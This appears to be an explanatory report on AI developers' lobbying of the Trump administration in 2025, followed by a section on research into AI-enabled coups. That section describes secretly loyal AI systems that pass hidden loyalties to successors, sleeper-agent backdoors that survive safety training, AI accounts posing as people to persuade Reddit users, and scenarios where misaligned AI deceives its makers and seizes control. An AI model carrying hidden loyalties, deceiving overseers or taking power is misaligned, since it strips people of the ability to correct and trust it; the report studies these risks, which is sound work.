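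OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It argued that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not. Meta wanted Trump to declare such training fair use by executive order. Anthropic took part in the same campaign through AI Progress (2025), a coalition that also includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition filed its own submission on copyright.

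OpenAI also supported public finance for data centres, including "government offtake and guarantees", tax credits and loans. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a product before the supplier has built the plant, so "guarantees" may have meant guaranteed purchases rather than loan guarantees. But OpenAI described the credits and loans as ways "to provide credit enhancement", which means public support that reduces lenders' risk. The submission is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that November that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

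Some requests would have limited the government's own use of AI. Google recommended keeping the existing restrictions on how national security agencies use AI, and Anthropic encouraged the White House to build on the 2024 framework that contained them. OpenAI listed "preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens" among its principles for democratic AI. Its detailed proposals applied such principles to foreign countries that wanted American chips, but it did not suggest a rule for the US government.

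| Request | Who asked | What the administration did | Who opposed it | Would it probably have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on state AI laws | OpenAI and Google; Meta and Microsoft in the Senate fight | Backed a moratorium, which the Senate removed (1 July 2025); told agencies to weigh state AI laws when awarding funds (23 July); ordered lawsuits against state laws (11 December) | 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, Anthropic | Doubtful, because the president's party was split |
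| Faster permits and more power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Declared an energy emergency (20 January); eased permits and offered federal land (23 July) | Environmental groups | Yes, since it began before the companies wrote |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta; Anthropic through a coalition | Made no rule; Trump endorsed the idea in a speech (23 July) | More than 400 Hollywood figures, newspaper groups | No rule to explain; courts are deciding the question |
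| Changes to export rules | OpenAI and Google for easier exports to friendly countries; Anthropic for tighter controls | Restricted the H20 (April) and reversed itself (July); withdrew Biden's chip rule (May); created export packages (July) | Anthropic, on chip sales to China | Probably, because Nvidia had more at stake than any developer |
| More federal use of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | Simplified AI purchasing (April); made the Pentagon awards and discount deals (June to September); told agencies to give staff access (23 July) | Ask Sage, over the dollar offers | Yes, in some form, as Biden's officials also wanted it |

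### The Action Plan and its orders

The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The plan is a list of recommended actions for agencies and did not change the law by itself. Parts of the text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), closely match the companies' submissions. OpenAI had suggested exempting AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews, and the plan recommends such exemptions for data centres. Anthropic had asked for AI tools across the federal workforce, and the plan would require agencies to provide them to every employee whose work could benefit. Meta got an endorsement of open models, and the plan leaves developers to decide whether to publish theirs.

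Trump signed three orders the same day. One sped up federal permits for large data centres and replaced Biden's order on federal sites. Another created a programme to help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software. The third restricted the models that agencies could buy.

The plan does not mention copyright, but Trump raised it in his speech that day, saying that a successful AI programme could not be expected to pay for every article or book it learned from. By then two federal judges in California had ruled, on the facts before them, that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. Trump did not issue the declaration that Meta had requested.

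The administration's export policy didn't follow any one developer's advice. OpenAI wanted to keep the three-tier structure of Biden's rule and put more countries in the top tier, while Anthropic wanted parts of it made stricter. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule. In April the department restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, as Anthropic had asked, but by the time the plan appeared the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia hand over a share of the revenue.

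Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission, though Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, was pleased that the plan included many of the Chamber's principles. Both could be right, since their requests overlapped with each other and with what Trump already wanted. His order of 23 January set the goal of removing barriers to AI before any company filed a submission.

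The plan also led to another round of requests. On its recommendation, OSTP (2025) asked in September which federal rules were holding AI back, with replies due by 27 October. OpenAI (2025) replied with the letter in which it sought the 35% tax credit for data centres. In the same letter, it welcomed the plan and a recent Energy Department step to streamline the state-by-state processes that slow new power projects.

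### The fight over state laws

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a Senate procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort there, therefore had to tie the moratorium to federal money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his committee's text linked it to $500 million of new broadband funding. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, blames the moratorium's failure partly on this awkward link to funding and on vague wording that covered more than Cruz's staff had claimed.

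Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, supported the moratorium, and that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Republican critics in the Senate warned about deepfakes, lost jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

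Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a compromise five-year moratorium that exempted some state laws, then abandoned it. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for the amendment once he knew he had lost.

Preemption also had support outside the AI industry. In testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads", Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, cited Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, who had asked Congress to override state AI laws, including his own state's. In Just Security's roundup of the March submissions, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, shares Google's and OpenAI's concern about a patchwork of state rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress had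 usually overridden state technology laws for three reasons: to avoid conflicting rules, to stop one state from setting policy for the others, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security. The companies' arguments fit that history, but the moratorium was harder to defend as a national standard because it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

After losing in Congress, the administration turned to federal funding. The Action Plan recommends that agencies limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, though it also promises not to interfere with "prudent" laws. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, quoted in CFO Dive, pointed out that the plan does not define a burdensome law or identify the funds at risk. TechTarget reported a similar complaint from Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports. Not knowing which grants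 a bill might cost their state can give legislators a reason to drop it.

In the autumn Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It has four main parts:

- the Justice Department creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws;
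- the Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers onerous;
- states with such laws risk losing some broadband money;
- White House advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchasing.

The order could not cancel any state law. OpenAI had made the same point in a footnote in March, and so did Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who opposed the order. The order could still make state laws expensive to keep, since a state might have to defend its law in court while losing grants. Nine months after their requests, OpenAI and Google had a sympathetic president and threats against the states, but not the exemption they had sought.

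### What the administration asked in return

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the third order of 23 July, made the clearest demand on developers. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it forbids. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

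Future contracts must contain these terms. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays the cost of removing the system. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

The order is much milder than Trump's speech. Suppliers can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), and agencies should avoid demanding model weights. The budget office has to allow for technical limits and can exempt national security systems. It issued its guidance on 11 December, three weeks late, and asked mainly for paperwork that large developers already produced, such as usage policies and summaries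 of how a model works.

Still, officials decide what counts as neutral, and the two principles leave them a lot of room. An official who disliked accurate answers about the president could call them partisan. Even without any agreement with officials, a company worried about its federal contracts might adjust its model before anyone complained. Developers usually train one base model for all their customers, so a change made for the government could alter what everyone else sees.

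No frontier developer publicly refused the terms. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order, and xAI praised the day's announcements. In August Meta settled a defamation lawsuit that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had brought over its chatbot's statements about him, and took him on as an adviser on political bias. In October OpenAI published a test that found signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers. In November Anthropic released a test that compares a model's replies to matched requests from opposite political sides. Its Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, slightly behind Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%.

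These figures come from the companies' tests of their own models, though outsiders can check Anthropic's because it released its method. Concern about chatbots' political slant predates the order. Meta had said in April that leading models tended to lean left. The order gave developers a commercial reason to publish measurements.

Trump also wanted investment figures he could announce. At a White House dinner in September 2025 for technology executives, including Altman, Brockman, Pichai and Zuckerberg, he asked how much they would spend in the United States. Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion by 2028. A microphone then picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with".

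### Lobbyists and officials

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, and Anthropic $280,000. Each reported about $3 million for 2025, more than ten times as much. Anthropic, the administration's main critic among the developers, slightly outspent OpenAI. Meta reported about $26 million, and Google's parent, Alphabet, well over $10 million. The larger companies also lobby on many issues besides AI, including children's safety and antitrust, so their totals are a poor guide to how hard they pushed on any of the five requests.

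The formal totals leave out much of the companies' access to the administration. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and signed its March submission, called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

Several of the officials came from the industry. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump's campaign, kept his firm, Craft Ventures, while serving as a part-time official. The White House gave him ethics waivers to let him work on policy that could affect his investments. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments among his holdings, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules. Kratsios had been a manager at Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser,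 came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The launch of the Action Plan shows how hard it had become to separate the administration from the industry. Trump announced his three orders at an event co-hosted by the *All-In* podcast, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Sacks is one of the podcast's hosts.

Former officials commonly join AI companies too. In early 2026 Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as its president. Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in the same term, to its board. Governments need technical expertise and companies want to understand government, so people move both ways. Sacks's case is more serious because he advised on AI policy while still holding stakes in AI companies.

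### Super PACs and donations

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light, national AI rules, and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were its leading backers. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety. Meta set up its own committees and put $20 million into one for California.

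In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and backs candidates from both parties.

NBC News reported that the committee Leading the Future annoyed White House aides because its staff included people who had worked for Democratic leaders. The White House evidently did not control the committee, although the two agreed on state laws.

Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, in September 2025. Brockman later told Wired that his political giving served OpenAI's mission. Musk, who had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in late June 2025, weeks after his public quarrel with the president. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were on the White House's list of donors to Trump's new ballroom. Google's share was $22 million from its settlement of Trump's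 lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube.

### Anthropic's opposition and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities and limit the risks. In September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it that month.

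In October Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to protect an established company from competitors. He blamed Anthropic for much of the wave of state AI bills, which he said was harming start-ups.

Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy and had praised the Action Plan. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. That exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for this law. Sacks's argument is stronger in the long run, because a start-up that grows past the threshold would face duties that Anthropic had years to prepare for, and rules written for a few large companies often spread.

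The companies Sacks did not accuse had also made requests that would have shaped the law to suit them. OpenAI had asked for a federal arrangement that would give liability protection to companies that cooperated, and Google had asked for rules that shifted responsibility to customers. Anthropic asked for duties it would have to meet itself, so simple self-interest explains its request less completely, though a company that sells itself as the safe choice gains when buyers care more about safety.

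### Was there an exchange?

The dates in this record often suggest an exchange, in which an official acted because of a gift or a promise, but in several cases the officials' work on a policy, or their support for it, appears to have come first. The General Services Administration announced a faster security review for cloud software on 24 March 2025, eleven days after OpenAI requested one, which is too little time for an agency to redesign such a programme. Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. came three months before the December order, but Sacks and Kratsios had supported the same policy since at least June.

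It is harder to tell whether AI developers influenced the dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office. On 9 May 2025 the office published a draft report concluding that some AI training would not be fair use. The White House dismissed Perlmutter the next day, and she challenged the dismissal in court. Developers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Trump had also just fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress, in a wider purge of officials. No public document shows that a developer asked for Perlmutter's removal.

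The officials' own accounts point to a more ordinary process. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at OSTP, credited agencies' comments with sharpening it and thanked the thousands of people who had sent submissions. He had reason to present the work well, and his thanks don't show whose comments mattered. Emails between the White House and the companies, or early drafts of the plan, would be much better evidence.

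## Why did AI safety researchers think a government and an AI developer might collude?

Congress, the courts and the press could see most of the bargaining over the Action Plan, and opponents stopped some of what the companies wanted. Some AI safety researchers worried about a future in which outsiders could no longer stop a government or a developer, and in which the two might work together. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this argument in detail. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published the paper on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after the inauguration and three months before the Pentagon awards.

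In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even one person seizes power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at work such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they wrote that such a coup would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today". They made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they thought the possible harm was great enough to prepare for.

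### Why rulers have needed many people

Even a dictator can't fight a war, collect taxes or run a police force alone. He depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign or tell someone. Davidson and colleagues regard this dependence as a crucial limit on power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. A third official carried it out, but the outcry damaged Nixon badly, and he resigned the following year.

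Davidson discussed the same dependence with the host Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, released on 7 August 2025. He distinguished military coups, in which commanders take over abruptly, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power one by one, as in Venezuela. He thought mature democracies had resisted military coups well but executive coups less well, and he named Hungary as a recent case of backsliding. He said that even successful plotters need cooperation afterwards, and that Ghana's military handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how the country was run.

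Capable AI could end this dependence by doing the helpers' work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have chips that perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion human workers. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an average American works, so the company would control the equivalent of the labour of about 5 million to 50 billion people.

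The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. At the low end, the AI workforce would be smaller than today's roughly 20 million full-time researchers worldwide. The paper treats the upper end as more plausible, but its argument about rulers doesn't depend on that, because a ruler would only need enough AI workers to replace the people who might refuse.

### A toy model of refusal

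A toy model, which does not come from Davidson and colleagues, illustrates why the number of helpers matters. If a plan needs all n of its helpers and each one independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is 0.95ⁿ.

| Helpers needed | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If each person independently had a 95% chance of complying, a plan that needed 100 people would almost always fail, while one that needed five would usually go ahead. Having AI do the work of the other 95 would raise the chance that nobody refused about 130-fold.

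The assumption that helpers decide independently overlooks the fact that people watch each other. Davidson told Filan about *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so they follow whomever they expect the others to follow. If all 100 helpers copy one general, who refuses 5% of the time, the plan goes ahead 95% of the time, as if it needed only one helper. Needing many helpers therefore protects a country only if enough of them decide for themselves.

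The model also assumes that a single refusal stops the plan. If the plotters needed only 90 of the 100 helpers, they would succeed about 99% of the time. Nixon only had to keep going down the chain of command until an official obeyed. A refusal helps much more if it also exposes the plan. The 5% chance that each helper refuses is also arbitrary. Davidson believes American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and if each helper refused half the time, five helpers would all comply only 3% of the time.

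A thousand copies of one AI model would tend to make the same decision, so they can't be treated as independent helpers. That is dangerous if the developer has trained the model to obey one leader. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a stronger check than a thousand soldiers who might each give way.

### AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, beginning with what they call singular loyalty. An AI workforce is singularly loyal if it follows the instructions of one leader or a small group, even when the law or the institution's rules point the other way. Their examples show how an institution could end up with such a workforce without anyone planning a coup:

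- A company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for wider ethical limits, but managers reject them because they would slow the work.
- Military officials buy robots to replace soldiers and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when they conflict.
- A popular president orders AI systems into every agency with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it.

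A crisis would make each of these more likely, because officials facing a war or a pandemic have less time for scrutiny.

Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the armed forces, but that its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, so he was not confident that the text would forbid a robot army that simply followed the commander-in-chief. Filan replied that the Supreme Court tends to follow the text of the law over its presumed intention, which would make the gap more serious.

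Even leaders with no wish to abuse their power would find it hard to write good rules for when AI systems should refuse orders. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may not know enough to judge, or people could feed it false information. An army whose robots refused orders whenever a legal question arose would be useless in a war, so generals would have honest reasons to want more obedient ones.

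### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to work for its official owner. Davidson and colleagues think executives at a leading developer are the likeliest source, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also be responsible. They worry most about the period when AI systems do most of the work of building new AI. A model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors, until one of them was used by the government or the armed forces.

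There is some evidence that hidden behaviour is possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models they called sleeper agents to behave well until a trigger, such as a later year, appeared in the prompt. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a fixed response to a trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that the system pursues flexibly in new situations. Davidson and his co-authors conceded that the deception researchers had so far produced was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

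The argument therefore depends on whether better AI helps plotters hide a loyalty more than it helps auditors find one. The authors worry that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, and perhaps no access to its training data. Davidson told Filan that a company would also run a long-term risk, because if someone kept a copy of the model, an auditor with better tools could discover the loyalty five years later.

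### Exclusive access to the strongest models

If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could use it to stop each other. Davidson and colleagues worried that a few people might have far better AI than anyone else. They noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. They also gave three reasons to expect fewer leading developers. Training costs were growing about 2.5-fold a year, a government might merge the leading projects, and a company that automated its own research first might pull far ahead.

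That last possibility depends on a forecast by Davidson, who estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A lead of a few months, which would have meant little in 2025, could then be decisive. The paper also listed evidence against concentration. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by about three times a year, so other groups could match a leading model a year or two later. More than twenty groups had trained the most expensive models since 2020, up from four before then. The paper described these trends as weaker than the pressures towards concentration, but gave no numbers to show this.

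Access to new models could also narrow inside a company. In 2025 many employees could use new models before the public, sometimes by months. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when the report came out. If AI systems replaced the researchers, only executives might have access to the newest models. Executives could also demand versions without safety limits or monitoring, claiming that such versions made them more productive. Officials could demand the same on national security grounds.

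Developers had no duty to tell the public what their unreleased models could do. Trump had also ended the requirement to report safety tests to the government when he revoked Biden's order, so officials could know as little as the public unless a company chose to tell them.

The risk factors could reinforce each other. A leader with the best AI could ask it how to win political support for obedient military systems, and a system openly loyal to a company's chief executive could help build secretly loyal successors.

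### What a head of state and a developer could each supply

Davidson and colleagues expect that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. They think these people would probably start with much smaller aims, such as winning a policy fight or staying ahead of a competitor. Some might believe seizing power was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

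In his interview with Filan, Davidson discusses the head of state and the company in turn. Comparing the two shows why they might be tempted to collude.

| What a coup would need | Head of state | Leaders of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest models | Would have to intervene heavily in the company's work | Have them by default |
| Control over how a model behaves | Would need the developer's help, or a contract that gives it | Direct, through training |
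| Authority to use AI in agencies and the armed forces | Already holds much of it | None, since customers decide what to use |
| A lawful-looking reason to act openly | Can claim to be exercising the powers of office | Little, so a company would have to hide any loyalty to itself |

A president who worked with a developer would not have to build a frontier model. The developer would not have to sneak anything past military auditors, because the president could order the armed forces to accept it. They could also involve few people, which the toy model suggests is a large advantage.

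The comparison leaves out the main weakness of such a partnership, that neither side could safely trust the other. A president could not easily tell whether the systems he received were loyal to him or to the developer. The developer's leaders would know that a president with an obedient army could take over their company. In a fictional scenario that Davidson and colleagues wrote to illustrate the three risk factors, the head of a government AI project fears how officials will use his technology, so he makes the military's systems secretly loyal to himself and overthrows the president.

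Officials might also force a company to cooperate. Davidson told Filan that if there were only a few leading companies, they could be in "quite a weak negotiation position" when the executive branch demanded models without safety limits. That would be coercion rather than collusion, but outsiders might struggle to tell the two apart because both could lead to the same contract.

### AI 2027 and other accounts

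*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, was published on 3 April 2025, twelve days before the Forethought report. It describes a fictional leading AI developer called OpenBrain. In October 2027, the press learns that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding its contract with the company and setting up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but backs down after employees protest.

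The committee votes six to four on whether to keep using the model, and the story has an ending for each result. In one, the company keeps going, and the AI eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and the developers rebuild the AI safely. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, and the committee ends up in control of superintelligent AI. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but the authors think its members would sooner or later have to give up their power or use AI to end democracy. They leave open which would happen.

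In the story, the committee starts as a public response to a real danger, not as an attempt to seize power. Its ten members gain more power than courts or voters can check because the technology advances so quickly. This route is less sinister than the one Davidson and colleagues describe, and perhaps more believable, since each step has a good justification. The story is also a warning about joint oversight bodies, which are a natural answer to either kind of misconduct alone.

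Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, was much more hopeful about a merger of state and company. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading developers would join it. He thought superintelligence would be safer under an official chain of command, backed by courts and Congress, than under the head of a start-up. Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with the weak controls of 2025, but he thought several regulated developers would be safer still because they could check each other.

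Power could also concentrate without a coup or a deal. In his 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago compared AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and he feared that governments and companies with AI workers would do the same. Davidson and colleagues noted in a footnote that a company with a lasting monopoly on AI could lawfully buy up most of a country's resources and become its government in practice, but they left this possibility out of their main analysis.

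### Who connected the argument to the events of 2025?

The Forethought report barely discusses the 2025 ties. It doesn't include the inauguration, held twelve weeks earlier, among its examples, and it came out before the Pentagon awards and the $1 chatbot deals. Stargate appears in one footnote, which cites its planned cost of $500 billion as evidence that few organisations will be able to afford frontier AI, but doesn't mention the president's part in the announcement. Davidson and colleagues based their argument on the history of coups and forecasts of AI progress, so it doesn't depend on any suspicion about Trump or the companies that courted him.

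In an August interview with Filan, Davidson said that many commentators thought democratic backsliding was happening "to a very large extent in the United States" and that Trump had come into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests. He used Musk as an example of a company leader who wanted more influence, and accused him of altering Grok's instructions "in a totally shameless way" to promote political views Musk liked. Davidson did not mention that Musk had also worked for the president until the end of May, which would have made Musk a better example of the overlap between state and developer. The episode came out three and a half weeks after the Pentagon awards, but it does not discuss them, Stargate or the inauguration.

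Davidson also told Filan that talk of coups can sound extreme and "like you're pointing fingers to individuals". In many settings he preferred phrases such as "system integrity" and "checks and balances". This may partly explain why researchers with this worry did not build their case around named officials and companies.

*Stargate AI-1*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, instead treated Stargate as expected spending on computing power. It quoted Yusuf Mahmood, who said the $500 billion was consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how far training could grow by 2030. The post added that this was a lot of money if it was all for OpenAI. This matters for exclusive access because whoever has the most computing power is likely to have the strongest models.

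Cybernetic Forests' *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built* opened with a photograph of Altman speaking at the White House while Trump watched. The article described infrastructure and urban renewal projects that had overreached and left communities with social and physical burdens. It criticized the alliance between government and industry but did not express a fear that the alliance would end democracy.

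In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could help a small group seize power, and included AI companies among those who might do so. In a passage on the concentration of wealth, he argued that data centres had become so important to American growth that they were tying the interests of technology companies to those of the government. He already saw the effects in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's opposition to regulating AI.

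Amodei was describing a relationship in which both sides avoid upsetting each other, which is much less than collusion. He also had an interest in the comparison, since Anthropic presented itself as the more independent company and had been arguing with the White House about regulation for months. Much of this debate happens in talks and private conversations, so some people who drew the same connection are probably missing from the written record.

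### Are the capabilities too far off?

The AI that federal agencies bought in 2025 could summarise documents, write code and carry out some tasks by itself, but it could not replace an army or a civil service. The Forethought paper acknowledged this and relied on forecasts that much stronger AI might arrive within five or ten years. It cited Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all expected such AI fairly soon and had commercial reasons to say so. It also cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI.

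Evidence on whether AI had the skills a plotter would need was mixed. Davidson told Filan that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. In one, run by the University of Zurich on Reddit, AI accounts tailored arguments to the people they replied to and were far more persuasive than most human commenters. Filan said he understood that the study would not be published, because the forum's rules did not allow AI accounts to pose as people. Davidson saw much less reason to think AI would soon be good at political strategy, since training gives a model little clear feedback on whether a complicated plan would have worked.

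He answered the objection by arguing that once a government has automated its agencies and armed forces, it will already have decided whom the AI obeys in a crisis, even if nobody discussed the question. This is a good reason to write rules early, but it doesn't show that the companies and officials of 2025 were preparing a coup. The objection remains strong against anyone who sees the chatbot contracts as preparation for one.

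### Would rival developers prevent it?

Arms manufacturers have supplied governments with weapons for generations, but Davidson told Filan that he knew of none that had used its weapons to seize power. He gave two reasons: armies supply the soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and governments buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. AI could weaken both protections, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and the market for the strongest models might shrink to one or two companies.

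The second protection remains as long as there are several strong developers. Davidson thought that even two would provide most of the benefit. Each could test the other's models for secret loyalties, and a military robot could run on one company's system while the other's could shut it down. These checks are useful against a plot by a single company, but they work less well against a head of state, who could deal only with the developer that accepted his terms and keep the others away from important systems. Rivals can protect the public only if they, or independent auditors, can see what the government is using.

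### Is misaligned AI the larger danger?

Many AI safety researchers worry more about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They fear that such a system might behave well in tests and then take power. Filan suggested that this danger could deter plotters. If a company could train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else, its executives should wonder whether the model was also hiding something from them. Even if they were 95% sure it was loyal, he argued, a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI would be a bad bet for people with comfortable lives.

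Davidson was not convinced. He said that a company would already have decided its model was safe enough to sell, and that training it to be loyal would not necessarily make it more likely to have goals of its own. Filan answered that the plotters would also have to push the model into government and the military faster than they otherwise would, which would add to the risk. Davidson agreed that this would make a worried company hesitate, but he expected companies to deploy their models widely anyway.

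Misalignment may not deter a head of state from attempting a coup, because he may not discover it in time. A president who wrongly believed that his military AI was loyal could use it to overthrow the constitution, and the AI could then replace him. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not researchers solve misalignment. The techniques that solve it could also make AI reliably obedient to one person.

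Davidson told Filan that he ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind a takeover by AI itself, but thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were studying them. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as for an AI takeover, and called the figure "very made up". He roughly reasoned that a coup would need perhaps two further steps, each with a 40% chance, for a combined 16%. He wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company or a head of state could each attempt one.

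Someone who thinks a human dictatorship would be far less bad than an AI takeover could argue that a coup might help, because a single ruler could end the race between developers that makes dangerous AI more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover would then be worth accepting if the chance of an AI takeover without it was above 10%. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a coup would reliably prevent an AI takeover. Anyone attempting such a coup would have to give AI systems enormous power and remove the people who could supervise them, which is close to what a misaligned AI would need to take over.

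## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

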